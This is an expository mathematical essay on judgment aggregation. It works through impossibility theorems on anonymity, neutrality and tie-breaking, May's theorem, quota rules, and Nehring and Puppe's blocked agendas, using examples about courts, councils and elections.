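The median rule returns rational outcomes on every agenda, but it is not a counterexample because its definition depends on the constraint, as Endriss and Grandi point out in *Binary Aggregation by Selection of the Most Representative Voter*. Adding the constraint "p or q" would remove "reject everything" from the candidate outcomes and so produce a different rule. A generalised dictatorship stays the same under every constraint. This is an advantage when a group cannot settle the constraint before it votes, because the outcome will satisfy any principle that every voter respected, even one proposed after the vote.

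Despite the name, some generalised dictatorships are anonymous. The average-voter rule copies the individual whose judgment set has the fewest total disagreements with the profile. If two people exchange judgment sets, the rule may copy a different person, but it returns the same judgment set. In the three-judge example, all three sets tie, as they do under the median rule. Grandi and Endriss show that a resolute version remains anonymous if its tie-breaking method is anonymous. A fixed ranking of judgment sets is anonymous, unlike a ranking of judges by seniority.

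Because the average-voter rule chooses only among submitted judgment sets, the group cannot adopt a compromise that nobody proposed. In an example from Endriss and Grandi, 41 people vote on three projects. Twenty reject only the first, ten reject only the second, and eleven reject only the third. Approving all three projects would produce 41 disagreements, one per person, but nobody voted for it. The rule instead adopts the answers of the group of twenty, which produce 42 disagreements, only one more. If the budget covers only two projects, no affordable outcome produces fewer than 42, so the restriction makes the result no worse.

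### Should a group treat its members alike?

The main argument for anonymity is that members of a group have equal standing. When Kenneth May used the condition in his 1952 theorem on majority rule, he noted that "a more usual label is equality". *On the Robustness of Majority Rule* links anonymity to voting equality among citizens, one of five criteria for democratic decisions proposed by the political theorist Robert Dahl.

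Bartholdi and colleagues reply that equality requires only equal roles, which the county system provides. Their reply is convincing for people who do not yet know which county they will live in. Once they know, the result can depend on where the county boundaries are, and whoever draws them can exploit this. Bartholdi and colleagues acknowledge the problem but treat it as separate from equity.

Anonymity also has the practical advantage that a group can apply an anonymous rule to unsigned ballots. Under a dictatorship, by contrast, announcing the outcome reveals the dictator's judgments. Ballots that show each voter's weight instead of a name can hide who cast them when many people have the same weight. But if only the chair has two votes, the chair's ballot is easy to recognise.

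A common argument for treating individuals unequally is that some are more competent than others. Suppose judge 1 answers a question correctly 90 per cent of the time, judges 2 and 3 do so 60 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent. A majority vote is then right 79.2 per cent of the time, so the court would do better by following judge 1. But the court has to know which judge is more reliable. If all three are right only 60 per cent of the time, following judge 1 lowers the court's accuracy from 64.8 per cent to 60. Unequal weights are therefore easiest to defend when the group has a record of past answers to check.

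Members may also have different stakes. Nehring and Puppe observe that differences in stakes or expertise can naturally lead to different weights on different issues. A road scheme might matter far more to the people who live beside it than to the rest of the town. But people can exaggerate what they stand to lose. And if the issues are logically connected, weights that seem fair on each one can produce an inconsistent set of decisions, as the division of labour among experts did.

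Finally, one person may have the right to decide some questions. Most people would want a patient to have the final say on her own treatment, which makes her a local dictator on that question. But rights can conflict. Suppose two flatmates each have the right to decide whether to keep a dog, and both accept that the flat has room for only one. If each judges that they alone should keep a dog, respecting both rights leads to two dogs, which violates the constraint they both accept. Such rights are guaranteed not to conflict only when the questions they cover are logically unconnected, and in that case the group could leave those questions off its agenda.

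Anonymity and resoluteness are separate properties, and a rule can have both, either one alone, or neither. The table gives one rule for each case, with its outcome when judge 1 accepts everything, judge 2 accepts only p, judge 3 accepts only q and judge 4 rejects everything. If judges 1 and 4 swap judgment sets, the unanimity rule and the median rule keep their results, while the dictatorship and the weighted median rule switch to rejecting everything.

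| | Resolute | Irresolute |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymous | Unanimity rule with "reject everything" as the default: reject everything | Median rule: accept only p, accept only q, or reject everything |
| Non-anonymous | Dictatorship of judge 1: accept everything | Median rule with double weight for judge 1: accept everything, accept only p, or accept only q |

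## Why a tied vote sets anonymity against a single outcome

The unanimity rule is anonymous and resolute, but it does not treat p and "not p" alike. When two judges disagree about whether there was a contract (p), the court rejects p, whichever judge accepts it. The court could avoid this bias by following the senior judge, which violates anonymity, or by returning both answers as tied, which violates resoluteness. The difficulty comes from the even split alone, so it arises even when the propositions are logically unconnected.

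### An impossibility theorem for even groups

Two propositions p and q are logically independent if all four combinations of answers to them are consistent. Suppose the agenda contains two such propositions and the number of individuals, n, is even. Then no resolute rule is anonymous, neutral, independent, complete and complement-free.

To prove this, divide the individuals into two equal halves, A and B, and suppose the group accepts p when exactly the members of A accept it.

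1. If A and B exchange judgment sets, exactly the members of B accept p. By anonymity the group still accepts p, and by independence it does so whenever exactly the members of B accept p.
2. Let B accept p and "not q", and let A accept "not p" and q. The group accepts p by step 1. Since "not q" has the same supporters as p, neutrality requires the group to accept "not q" too.
3. Let B accept "not p" and "not q", and let A accept p and q. The supporters of "not q" are the same as in step 2, so by independence the group accepts it. They are also the supporters of "not p", so by neutrality the group accepts "not p". But exactly the members of A accept p, so the group accepts p as well, which violates complement-freeness.

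If the group instead rejects p when exactly the members of A accept it, then by the same steps it rejects both p and "not p" in the last profile, which violates completeness.

The proof never uses consistency, so no rule for an even number of people has all five properties, even if the group tolerates contradictions between different propositions. With that tolerance, an odd group can use majority voting, which has all five. The theorem also applies to the court when it has an even number of judges, since p and q are logically independent.

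Tied votes are common in small groups. If ten people each independently accept p with probability one half, the vote ties about 25 per cent of the time. With a hundred people, the chance of a tie is still 8 per cent, though it falls quickly if opinion leans to one side.

### Why the theorem needs independence

Endriss states this impossibility for the agenda of p, q and their negations, but omits independence from the conditions. Without it the statement is false, as the following rule shows. The group follows the majority wherever there is one. The group accepts p if the vote on p ties. It also accepts q if the vote on q ties, unless the supporters of q are exactly the opponents of p, in which case it rejects q.

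This rule always gives exactly one answer to each question, so it is complete and complement-free. It is anonymous because exchanging judgment sets changes neither the number of votes nor whether the supporters of q are the opponents of p. It is also neutral. If p and q have the same supporters and the votes tie, the group accepts both. If p and "not q" have the same supporters and the votes tie, the supporters of q are exactly the opponents of p, so the group accepts both p and "not q". The other pairs that can share supporters are "not p" with "not q" and "not p" with q, and in a tie the group rejects both propositions in the pair.

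Two profiles show that the rule violates independence:

| Person 1 | Person 2 | Group |
|---|---|---|
| p, q | not p, not q | p, q |
| not p, q | p, not q | p, not q |

Person 1 is the only supporter of q in both profiles, but the group accepts q in one and rejects it in the other.

The rule is biased, since it settles every tie on p in favour of p. Neutrality does not exclude this bias because it compares only propositions with the same supporters, which p and "not p" never have. The proof of the theorem had to compare them indirectly, through q. Independence made that possible by allowing a judgment to carry over from one profile to another.

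### Relabelling the propositions

*Renaming neutrality* compares p with "not p" directly. A relabelling σ replaces each proposition on the agenda with a proposition on the agenda, one to one, so that negations remain negations and rational judgment sets remain rational. Renaming neutrality requires that

F(σ(J₁), …, σ(Jₙ)) = σ(F(J₁, …, Jₙ))

for every profile and every relabelling. If everyone's judgments are relabelled in the same way, the group's judgments must be too.

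With this condition, the impossibility holds even without independence. Suppose the agenda consists of logically independent propositions and their negations, and n is even. Let half the individuals accept p and the other half reject it, and let everyone agree on all the other questions. Swapping p and "not p" then has the same effect as swapping the two halves' judgment sets. Anonymity therefore requires the outcome to stay the same, while renaming neutrality requires p and "not p" to trade places in it. An outcome that contains exactly one of them cannot meet both requirements.

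In *Most Equitable Voting Rules*, Xia (2022) gives the same argument for two voters who disagree about which of two alternatives is better, and notes that many regard the result as folklore.

On an agenda with two logically independent propositions, a rule that is both neutral and independent applies the same test to every proposition that could be either true or false, so it also satisfies renaming neutrality. A rule can satisfy renaming neutrality without being both neutral and independent, and this matters when a vote ties. Suppose four people judge p and q. One accepts both, one accepts only p, and two accept only q, so the vote on p is tied. The group could adopt the most common judgment set, {not p, q}, without any bias towards "not p", because if everyone's judgments on p were reversed, the most common set would be {p, q}. An independent rule cannot break the tie this way, because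 it uses only the judgments on p to decide p. Without independence, a tie is a problem only if the rest of the profile is symmetrical too.

### A test for any agenda

This suggests a general test. Let a profile's *counts* be the numbers of individuals who hold each rational judgment set. A relabelling leaves the counts unchanged if it turns the profile into a reordering of itself. The test is as follows:

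*An anonymous resolute rule with renaming neutrality and rational outcomes exists if and only if, for every profile, some rational judgment set is unchanged by all the relabellings that leave the profile's counts unchanged.*

The condition is necessary. Suppose such a rule F exists, and let σ leave the counts of a profile (J₁, …, Jₙ) unchanged. The relabelled profile is a reordering of the original, so by anonymity it has the same outcome. By renaming neutrality, its outcome is σ(F(J₁, …, Jₙ)). So σ leaves F(J₁, …, Jₙ) unchanged, and this outcome is rational by assumption.

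To show that the condition is sufficient, we group two profiles into the same family if relabelling and reordering can turn one into the other. We choose one profile from each family and give it a rational outcome X that passes the test. Every other profile in the family is a reordering of some relabelling σ of the chosen profile, so we give it the outcome σ(X).

This definition is consistent because any two relabellings σ and τ that lead to the same profile, up to reordering, also give the same outcome. Applying σ and then undoing τ leaves the counts of the chosen profile unchanged, so it also leaves X unchanged, which means σ(X) = τ(X). The resulting rule is anonymous and satisfies renaming neutrality by construction.

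Xia proves a closely related result for voting, where the outcome is a ranking or a set of winners and the relabellings permute the alternatives.

### Independent propositions and May's theorem

On an agenda of k logically independent propositions and their negations, a relabelling can permute the propositions and swap any of them with its negation, so two propositions have eight relabellings. Every group with an even number of members fails the test, because its members can split evenly on p and agree on everything else. Every group with an odd number of members passes, because majority voting is anonymous, satisfies renaming neutrality and always gives a rational outcome on this agenda.

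For a single proposition p and an odd number of people n, majority rule is the only resolute rule that is anonymous, monotonic and neutral under renaming. By anonymity, the group's judgment depends only on how many people accept p. Suppose the group accepts p with k supporters, where k is less than n/2. By monotonicity it also accepts p with n − k supporters, since n − k is larger. But exchanging p and "not p" turns k supporters of p into n − k, so renaming neutrality requires the group to reject p with n − k supporters, which is a contradiction. The group must therefore reject p whenever a minority accepts it and, by the same exchange, accept p whenever a majority does.

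This is the simplest form of May's 1952 theorem. Endriss proves a version for larger agendas. If n is odd and the agenda has two logically independent propositions, majority voting is the only rule that is anonymous, neutral, independent, monotonic, complete and complement-free. He adds that this reduces to May's theorem on an agenda with a single proposition, but that is true only if neutrality means renaming neutrality. Ordinary neutrality never applies to p and "not p", so it would also allow a rule that accepts p as soon as one person does.

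May's own theorem also covers even-sized groups, because he allows ties, and it lets voters be indifferent. In place of monotonicity he requires *positive responsiveness*, which means that if an option is winning or tied and one voter changes their vote in its favour, it must win outright. When two options have equal support, exchanging them leaves the counts unchanged, so anonymity and neutrality force a tie. If one option then gains a vote, positive responsiveness makes it the winner. Majority rule is the only rule that satisfies all three conditions, and it fails to produce a single outcome only when support is equal.

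### The court passes the test

The court's agenda has much less symmetry. The proposition "p and q" is in only one of the four rational judgment sets, while "not (p and q)" is in three and each of the other propositions is in two. Since a relabelling turns rational sets into rational sets, it must leave "p and q" and its negation in place. It also cannot turn p into "not p" or "not q", because p is consistent with "p and q", while "not p" and "not q" are not. The only relabelling that changes anything therefore swaps p with q and "not p" with "not q".

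This exchange turns "accept only p" into "accept only q", but leaves "accept everything" and "reject everything" unchanged. Every profile thus has at least two outcomes that pass the test, and a suitable rule, such as the unanimity rule, exists for any number of judges.

A court with two judges passes the test, while a group judging only p and q would fail, because the conjunction makes p logically different from "not p", even though it tells the judges nothing new about whether there was a contract. The plaintiff needs both p and q, while the defendant needs only one of their negations. Renaming neutrality restricts a rule only where the agenda has symmetries, and this agenda has none between p and "not p", so the court may settle all its ties against the plaintiff. It still cannot combine ordinary neutrality with independence and anonymity. The theorem for even groups rules this out when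 the number of judges is even, and List and Pettit's theorem does so when it is odd.

In the three-judge example, swapping p and q turns judge 2's judgment set into judge 3's and leaves judge 1's unchanged, so the counts stay the same. A resolute rule that satisfies anonymity and renaming neutrality must therefore accept everything or reject everything. Only "accept everything" is among the median rule's three tied outcomes. Just one of that rule's three anonymous resolute refinements therefore satisfies renaming neutrality, and under it the defendant is liable.

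With five judges, no resolute refinement of the median rule has both properties. Suppose one judge accepts everything, two accept only p, and two accept only q. "Accept only p" and "accept only q" tie with six disagreements each, while rejecting everything has seven and accepting everything has eight. Exchanging p and q leaves the counts unchanged but turns each tied outcome into the other, so the court cannot choose between them without favouring p or q. Xia shows that ties in voting rules raise the same difficulty, and constructs refinements that keep both kinds of symmetry in every profile where this is possible.

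### Rankings and the Condorcet cycle

An odd number of individuals is enough for the first two agendas, but not always for rankings. On the ranking agenda for three alternatives, one can relabel the propositions in twelve ways by permuting the alternatives, reversing every comparison, or doing both.

In Condorcet's puzzle, three individuals rank x above y above z, y above z above x, and z above x above y. Replacing x with y, y with z, and z with x turns the first ranking into the second, the second into the third, and the third into the first, so the number of individuals holding each ranking stays the same. The relabelling also turns "x is better than y" into "y is better than z", "y is better than z" into "z is better than x", and "z is better than x" into "x is better than y". A judgment set that it leaves unchanged must therefore contain all three of these propositions or none of them.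 If the set is complete, it is one of the two cycles, neither of which is rational. The test therefore fails with three individuals, even though the vote on each proposition is not tied.

Feys (2026), in *An Axiomatic Theory of Tie-Breaking*, finds the same pattern in sport. Three teams may be level on points, have beaten one another in a cycle by the same margin, and have identical results against everyone else. Nothing in the match record distinguishes them, so football regulations call for drawing lots or using other information from outside the record. Feys proves that if such a case can occur, no rule can both treat all competitors alike and always produce a strict ranking. The obstacle is more severe for rankings than for the court, because permuting the alternatives changes every ranking, whereas exchanging p and q leaves two of the court's four rational judgment sets unchanged.

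### When a group can rank or elect without ties

For rankings, the test reduces to a simple arithmetic condition. Suppose n individuals each rank m alternatives. Bubboloni and Gori (2014), in *Anonymous and neutral majority rules*, prove that an anonymous resolute rule that treats the alternatives alike and returns a ranking exists if and only if

gcd(n, m!) = 1,

where gcd is the greatest common divisor and m! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to m. In other words, no whole number from 2 to m may divide n.

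If some number c from 2 to m does divide n, Condorcet's puzzle has a larger version in which the individuals form c equal groups. Every group ranks the same c alternatives at the top, but their order rotates by one place from each group to the next. Everyone ranks the remaining alternatives below these, in the same order. Rotating the c alternatives then leaves the number of individuals with each ranking unchanged, but it changes every possible collective ranking.

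Conversely, suppose a permutation of the alternatives leaves the counts of some profile unchanged, and let r be the smallest number of applications that returns every alternative to its starting place. Any smaller number of applications changes every ranking, so the permutation sorts the rankings into cycles of length r. All the rankings in a cycle have the same number of supporters, so r divides n. If the permutation moves any alternative, r has a prime factor no greater than m, and this factor also divides n. So if gcd(n, m!) = 1, only the permutation that moves nothing leaves the counts unchanged, and the group may give the profile any ranking.

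With five individuals and three alternatives, the 7,776 possible profiles fall into 42 families. The group can choose any of six rankings for one profile in each family, so Bubboloni and Gori count 6⁴² suitable rules.

These rules need not treat a ranking and its reverse alike, but renaming neutrality on the ranking agenda also requires this. Bubboloni and Gori add that requirement in *Symmetric majority rules* (2015) and find that the arithmetic condition stays the same.

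Two voters cannot rank two alternatives under these conditions, since gcd(2, 2!) = 2. Xia's introduction states that the impossibility holds when m is greater than the smallest divisor of n above 1. This should be "greater than or equal to", because Xia's opening proof shows that the impossibility also holds for two voters and two alternatives.

Choosing a single winner is sometimes easier than choosing a ranking, because a permutation can leave one alternative in place even though it changes every ranking. Ozkes and Sanver (2020) restate a result of Hervé Moulin in *Anonymous, neutral, and resolute social choice revisited*. For n voters and m alternatives, an anonymous and neutral rule that always chooses one winner exists if and only if m is not a sum of divisors of n greater than 1. The sum may have a single term, include n itself, or repeat a divisor. No such rule exists for two voters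 and two alternatives, because 2 divides 2.

Repetition matters for two voters and four alternatives, since 4 = 2 + 2 uses the number 2 twice. Suppose one voter ranks the alternatives w, x, y, z and the other ranks them x, w, z, y. Exchanging w with x and y with z moves every alternative but leaves the number of voters with each ranking unchanged.

The table applies both conditions to small groups:

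| Voters | 2 alternatives | 3 alternatives | 4 alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | neither | winner only | neither |
| 3 | winner and ranking | neither | winner only |
| 4 | neither | winner only | neither |
| 5 | winner and ranking | winner and ranking | winner and ranking |
| 6 | neither | neither | neither |

The "winner only" cases are of limited use. If two voters both rank z last but disagree about whether x or y is best, exchanging x and y leaves the counts unchanged, so only z can win. In *The finer structure of resolute, neutral, and anonymous social choice correspondences*, Campbell and Kelly (2015) prove that whenever m is greater than the smallest prime factor of n, every such rule sometimes chooses an alternative that everyone ranks near the bottom. They also show that if n has at least two different prime factors, suitable rules exist for only finitely many values of m. For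 example, with ten voters, there can only be three alternatives.

Moulin also found a stronger condition, gcd(n, m!) = 1, for groups that never elect an alternative when everybody prefers the same other one. This is also the condition for rankings. *Anonymous and neutral social choice* (Doğan and Giritligil, 2022) analyses the conditions for winners and for rankings with a single method from group theory.

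All these conditions assume that voters rank every alternative. In the 2021 Democratic primary for mayor of New York City, voters could rank up to five of 13 candidates, and Xia shows that no anonymous and neutral rule could guarantee a single winner. In a smaller election with 101 voters who each rank all 13 candidates, an anonymous and neutral rule can always pick a single winner, because 101 is a prime number greater than 13. But if voters may name just one candidate, seven candidates could get five votes each and the other six could get eleven each (35 + 66 = 101). Rotating the seven among themselves and the six among themselves moves every candidate but leaves the counts unchanged, so no anonymous and neutral rule can pick a single winner, even though the number of voters is a large prime.

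## Anonymous rules that decide each proposition separately

A court with an odd number of judges never has a tied vote on a single proposition, and anonymous resolute rules for it are easy to find. Most of them violate independence, which requires the court to decide each proposition by a vote on that proposition alone. None of the rules that satisfy independence is also neutral.

### The List and Pettit theorem

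List and Pettit proved in 2002 that if a group of two or more people has p, q and "p and q" on its agenda, no resolute rule is anonymous, neutral, independent, complete and consistent.

If the number of people n is even, no such rule exists by the theorem for even groups, since every consistent outcome is complement-free. For odd n, the following proof fills in the steps of a short argument by Endriss.

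1. By independence and anonymity, the group's judgment on a proposition depends only on how many people accept it.
2. Let k people accept both p and q while the rest reject both. Then p and q have the same supporters, so by neutrality the group accepts both or neither. By step 1, k supporters are therefore enough for p in any profile exactly when they are enough for q. If k people accept only q and the rest accept only p, the same reasoning links q with "not p". If k people reject everything and the rest accept everything, it links "not p" with "not (p and q)". So k supporters are enough for all four propositions or for none of them.
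3. Let (n − 1)/2 people accept everything, one accept only p, one accept only q, and the remaining (n − 3)/2 reject everything. Then p, q and "not (p and q)" have (n + 1)/2 supporters each, so by step 2 the group accepts all three or none.
4. Accepting all three violates consistency. If the group accepts none of them, completeness requires it to accept "not p", "not q" and "p and q", which also violates consistency.

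With three judges, the profile in step 3 is the standard example. Two judges accept each of p, q and "not (p and q)", and one accepts each of their negations. Majority voting therefore accepts p, q and "not (p and q)", which is the first contradiction in step 4. The rule that accepts a proposition when an odd number of judges accept it selects the three negations instead, which is the second contradiction.

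Step 2 has to use "not p" because p and "not (p and q)" can have exactly the same supporters only if everyone accepts both. Anyone who rejected both would be rejecting p while accepting "p and q", which is inconsistent.

The proof uses neither monotonicity nor unanimity preservation, so the court could not avoid the result by allowing rules that sometimes go against unanimous opinion or count extra support against a proposition. List and Pettit (2004) prove similarly that no anonymous rule for strictly ranking three or more alternatives can decide every pairwise comparison separately, by the same test, and always return a ranking. So none of the many rules that Bubboloni and Gori counted for five voters and three alternatives is independent.

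### Quota rules

Without neutrality, anonymity, independence, completeness and consistency are compatible, but only barely. A rule that accepts every proposition whatever the judges think satisfies all four. Unanimity preservation excludes such constant rules, so the question is what remains when it replaces neutrality.

A group may have good reasons to give up neutrality. Dietrich and List (2007), in *Judgment Aggregation by Quota Rules*, point out that many decision-making bodies demand more support for important propositions, such as constitutional amendments, than for ordinary legislation. A *quota rule* allows for this by assigning every proposition s on the agenda a quota m(s). The group accepts s when at least m(s) people do.

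Quota rules are exactly the rules that are anonymous, independent and monotonic. Every quota rule has these properties. Conversely, under an anonymous and independent rule, whether the group accepts a proposition depends only on how many people support it. By monotonicity, if k supporters are enough, so are k + 1. The group therefore accepts the proposition whenever its supporters reach the smallest sufficient number, which is the quota, and rejects it otherwise.

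The characterization allows quotas from 0, at which the group always accepts the proposition, to n + 1, at which it never does. Dietrich and List exclude both extremes, leaving quotas from 1 to n, by requiring that the group accept each proposition in some profile and reject it in another. Unanimity preservation also excludes them when outcomes are rational and every proposition on the agenda could be either true or false, as the rest of this discussion assumes.

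### Which quotas give rational outcomes

Nehring and Puppe give two conditions that are together necessary and sufficient for a quota rule to return a rational judgment set in every profile:

- m(s) + m(not s) = n + 1 for every proposition s on the agenda.
- For every minimally inconsistent set, the sum of n − m(s) over its members s is less than n.

The first condition makes the outcome complete and complement-free. If the group needs m(s) supporters to accept s, it rejects s when at most m(s) − 1 people accept it, meaning at least n + 1 − m(s) people reject it. The quota for "not s" must therefore be n + 1 − m(s) for the group to accept exactly one of s and "not s".

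The second condition ensures consistency because it makes the group reject at least one proposition in every minimally inconsistent set. The *allowance* of s, n − m(s), is the largest number of people who can reject s while the group still accepts it. Each of the n people has rational judgments and so rejects at least one proposition in the set. If the allowances of the propositions in the set add up to less than n, some proposition has more opponents than its allowance, so the group rejects it.

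If the allowances add up to n or more, the group contradicts itself in some profile. Because the set is minimally inconsistent, each person can consistently reject one proposition in it and accept all the others. These n rejections can be distributed so that no proposition has more opponents than its allowance, and the group then accepts the whole set.

The first condition means that the allowances of a proposition and its negation add up to n − 1. The second means that the allowances of the propositions in any minimally inconsistent set add up to at most n − 1, because allowances are whole numbers.

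For the court, let x, y and z be the allowances of p, q and "p and q". Their negations have allowances n − 1 − x, n − 1 − y and n − 1 − z. Apart from the pairs of a proposition and its negation, the agenda has three minimally inconsistent sets:

| Minimally inconsistent set | Condition on the allowances | Simplified |
|---|---|---|
| "p and q", "not p" | z + (n − 1 − x) ≤ n − 1 | z ≤ x |
| "p and q", "not q" | z + (n − 1 − y) ≤ n − 1 | z ≤ y |
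| p, q, "not (p and q)" | x + y + (n − 1 − z) ≤ n − 1 | x + y ≤ z |

The first and third conditions give x + y ≤ z ≤ x, so y must be 0. Similarly, the second and third give x = 0, and then z is 0 as well. The quota for each of p, q and "p and q" is therefore n, and the quota for each negation is 1. The only quota rule that meets these conditions is the unanimity rule with "reject everything" as the default, which accepts each of the three propositions only when all the judges do.

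Checking a rule directly requires going through every profile, and a court with nine judges has 4⁹ = 262,144 profiles. The three conditions in the table are the same for a court of any size.

On some agendas no quotas work. Dietrich and List imagine a government that must judge whether a country has weapons of mass destruction (a), whether to take action against it (b), and whether action is right if and only if the country has such weapons ("a if and only if b"). Any two of these judgments fix the third, so there are four minimally inconsistent sets of three propositions, one for each way of judging a and b, combined with the wrong judgment on the third. Each of the six propositions on the agenda (these three and their negations) appears in two of these sets, so the allowances over all four sets add up to twice 3(n − 1), or 6(n − 1). But the second condition permits at most n − 1 per set,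 or 4(n − 1) in total.

By the same count, there is no quota rule for rankings of three alternatives. The two possible cycles, one in each direction, together contain all six propositions. The allowances of these propositions add up to 3(n − 1), which exceeds the permitted maximum of 2(n − 1). With more alternatives, the agenda still contains these two cycles, so there is no quota rule for those rankings either.

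### When majority voting works

Majority voting gives every proposition the same quota, which must be (n + 1)/2 by the first condition. This is a whole number only if n is odd. Each allowance is then (n − 1)/2. Two allowances add up to n − 1, the most the second condition permits, so three or more violate it if the group has at least three members. So for groups of three or more, majority voting always returns a rational judgment set if and only if n is odd and every minimally inconsistent set has at most two members.

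Unconnected propositions pass this test, and so do some connected ones. Suppose three judges must decide whether a defendant should pay at least £1,000, at least £2,000 and at least £3,000 in damages. A judge is inconsistent only if she accepts a higher amount and rejects a lower one, so every inconsistency involves just two propositions. If one judge favours no damages, another £1,000 and the third £3,000, majorities accept "at least £1,000" and reject the other two propositions, so the award is the middle judge's figure of £1,000.

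Majority voting can also be consistent in a particular profile on a more complex agenda. Endriss reports Dietrich and List's result that the majority outcome is consistent if every minimally inconsistent set contains two propositions that nobody accepts together. Any two majorities share at least one member, so two such propositions cannot both have majority support. The three-judge example fails this condition because, for each pair of propositions in {p, q, "not (p and q)"}, some judge accepts both. If no judge had accepted both p and q, the majority outcome would have been consistent.

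Whether an agenda passes the test depends on which questions are put to a vote as well as on their subject. Nehring and Puppe show this with rankings that allow ties. A set of alternatives is a bottom group of a ranking if each of its members ranks below every alternative outside it. Voters could decide whether each set is a bottom group instead of comparing alternatives in pairs. The answers determine the ranking, and two sets can be bottom groups of the same ranking only if one contains the other. All minimally inconsistent sets on this agenda are therefore pairs, so majority voting gives consistent results when the number of voters is odd.

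In Condorcet's puzzle, the only bottom group that the three rankings share is the set of all the alternatives. The majority therefore ranks x, y and z as equals, which removes the cycle. Nehring and Puppe leave it to the reader to decide whether this solves the problem of aggregating preferences.

A serious drawback of the rule is that it can rank two alternatives as equal even when everybody prefers one to the other. Suppose one person ranks z above x above w above y, a second ranks w above x above y above z, and a third ranks x above y above z above w. No two of them agree on any bottom group smaller than the whole set, so majority voting ranks all four alternatives as equal, although everybody prefers x to y. The rule respects unanimous answers to the questions on the agenda, but "is x better than y?" is no longer one of those questions.

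### Conditional entailment and blocked agendas

The quota conditions apply to one agenda and one group size at a time. Nehring and Puppe also found a general test for whether an anonymous rule exists, based on how the propositions on the agenda constrain one another.

A proposition s *conditionally entails* a different proposition t if some minimally inconsistent set contains both s and "not t". Anyone who accepts every member of that set except "not t" must then accept t. On the court's agenda, for example, p conditionally entails "p and q", because the set consisting of p, q and "not (p and q)" is minimally inconsistent. If s conditionally entails t, then "not t" also conditionally entails "not s", because the same set contains both s and "not t".

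If s conditionally entails t, then under an independent, unanimity-preserving rule with rational outcomes, every coalition C that wins for s also wins for t. Let Y be the other members of the minimally inconsistent set that contains s and "not t". Suppose the members of C accept s, t and everything in Y, while everyone else accepts "not s", "not t" and everything in Y. The group accepts s because C wins for it, and accepts everything in Y because everybody does. It cannot consistently accept "not t", so it accepts t. Since exactly the members of C accept t, independence implies that C wins for t.

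The same holds along a chain in which each proposition conditionally entails the next. An agenda is *blocked* if it contains a proposition s with one chain leading from s to "not s" and another leading back. The same coalitions must then win for s and for "not s", even without assuming neutrality. Under an anonymous rule, an even split over s makes the group accept both s and "not s" or reject both, as in the earlier theorem for even groups.

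If the agenda is not blocked, a unanimity rule works for every group size, provided that it has a suitable default. The default must be a judgment set D that contains everything its members conditionally entail. One can build D step by step:

1. Choose a proposition s such that neither s nor "not s" is in D yet. Since the agenda is not blocked, at least one of the two has no chain leading to its negation. Add that one to D, together with everything that chains from it reach.
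2. Repeat until D contains one proposition from every pair.

These additions never conflict with each other or with D. If chains from s reached both t and "not t", reversing the chain to "not t" would give a chain from t to "not s". Joining this to the chain from s to t would give a chain from s to "not s". If a chain from s reached the negation of something already in D, reversing it would show that "not s" was already in D.

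No two members of D can belong to the same minimally inconsistent set, since one would conditionally entail the negation of the other, and D would have to contain that negation as well. So D is consistent. Under the unanimity rule with D as its default, members of D have a quota of 1 and an allowance of n − 1, while all other propositions have a quota of n and an allowance of 0. Each minimally inconsistent set contains at most one member of D, so the allowances of its members add up to at most n − 1, and the outcome is therefore always rational.

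This proves the main theorem: *anonymous, independent, unanimity-preserving rules with rational outcomes exist for all group sizes if and only if the agenda is not blocked.*

The court's agenda is not blocked. A chain leads from p to "p and q", then to q, then to "not p". But "not p" conditionally entails only "not (p and q)", and chains from there reach only "not p" and "not q". So no chain leads from the negations back to p, q or "p and q". This is also why the only suitable default is to reject everything.

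Dietrich and List (2013) illustrate the same case using an agenda with the propositions a, b and "if a then b". They correctly conclude that the agenda is not blocked, but their explanation that no chain leads from any proposition to its negation is wrong. A chain leads from a to "not (if a then b)", then to "not b", and then to "not a". The agenda is not blocked because no chain leads back from "not a" to a.

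For a blocked agenda, they use a, "a and b", "a and not b", and "a and c". Suppose a town council is considering a new bridge, which would be made of either steel or concrete and might charge a toll. The propositions are then that the town should build a bridge, a steel bridge, a concrete bridge, and a toll bridge. One chain leads from "bridge" to "no bridge":

- "Bridge" conditionally entails "concrete bridge", given "no steel bridge".
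- "Concrete bridge" entails "no steel bridge".
- "No steel bridge" conditionally entails "no bridge", given "no concrete bridge".

Another chain leads back from "no bridge" to "bridge". "No bridge" entails "no steel bridge", which conditionally entails "concrete bridge", given "bridge", and "concrete bridge" entails "bridge". If four councillors split two against two over whether to build a bridge, no rule of the required kind can settle the question. The council could avoid this by voting only on whether to build a bridge and whether any bridge should be made of steel, since the answers to these two questions are logically unconnected. It would still need to break ties, but it could use a default answer for each question.

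### Odd groups and the role of monotonicity

On a blocked agenda, an odd group can sometimes use a quota rule when an even group cannot. If s and "not s" must have the same winning coalitions, a quota rule must give both the quota (n + 1)/2, so the group must decide s by majority. An odd group can do this as long as no minimally inconsistent set contains three propositions that all require a majority vote.

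Nehring and Puppe construct an agenda where this works, with five propositions, a, b, c, u and v, and their negations. There are no constraints among a, b and c unless u or v is true. If u is true, then a implies c, at least one of a and b is true, and at least one of b and c is true. If v is true, then b implies a, and c is incompatible with both a and b. Finally, u and v cannot both be true.

The agenda is blocked because one chain of conditional entailments leads from a to "not a" and another leads back. Given u, a entails c, and given v, c entails "not a". Given u, "not a" entails b, and given v, b entails a.

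For an odd group, exactly one quota rule works. It decides a, b and c by majority and accepts u or v only if every member does. If the group accepts u, every member has accepted it, so every member's judgments on a, b and c satisfy the constraints u imposes. Each of those constraints involves only two of the three propositions, so the majority outcome satisfies them too. The same is true of v. If the group accepts neither, it can accept any combination of a, b and c.

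Nehring and Puppe consider such agendas contrived and unlikely to matter in practice. They add, crediting an editor, that a group with an even number of members could use the same rule if one member had two votes. This violates anonymity, but only slightly in a large group.

Their original proofs assume monotonicity, which allows them to use quotas. Dietrich and List's 2013 paper removes this assumption. The argument about winning coalitions above does not need it, so for even groups with a blocked agenda, no anonymous, independent and unanimity-preserving rule guarantees rational outcomes, even if extra support is allowed to hurt a proposition. If the agenda is not blocked, the unanimity rule meets all these conditions and is also monotonic. Dietrich and List note that it is unusual for the agenda condition to stay the same without monotonicity, because earlier theorems about dictatorship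 then needed an additional condition on the agenda.

For a group with a given odd number of members, however, monotonicity can make a difference. No quota rule works for the government's agenda of a, b and "a if and only if b", but the rule that accepts a proposition when an odd number of people accept it always gives a rational outcome. A set of answers to these three questions is rational exactly when it accepts one or all three of the propositions, so each person accepts an odd number of them. Since the number of people is also odd, the total number of acceptances is odd, and so an odd number of the propositions have an odd number of supporters. The group accepts exactly those propositions, so its outcome is rational.

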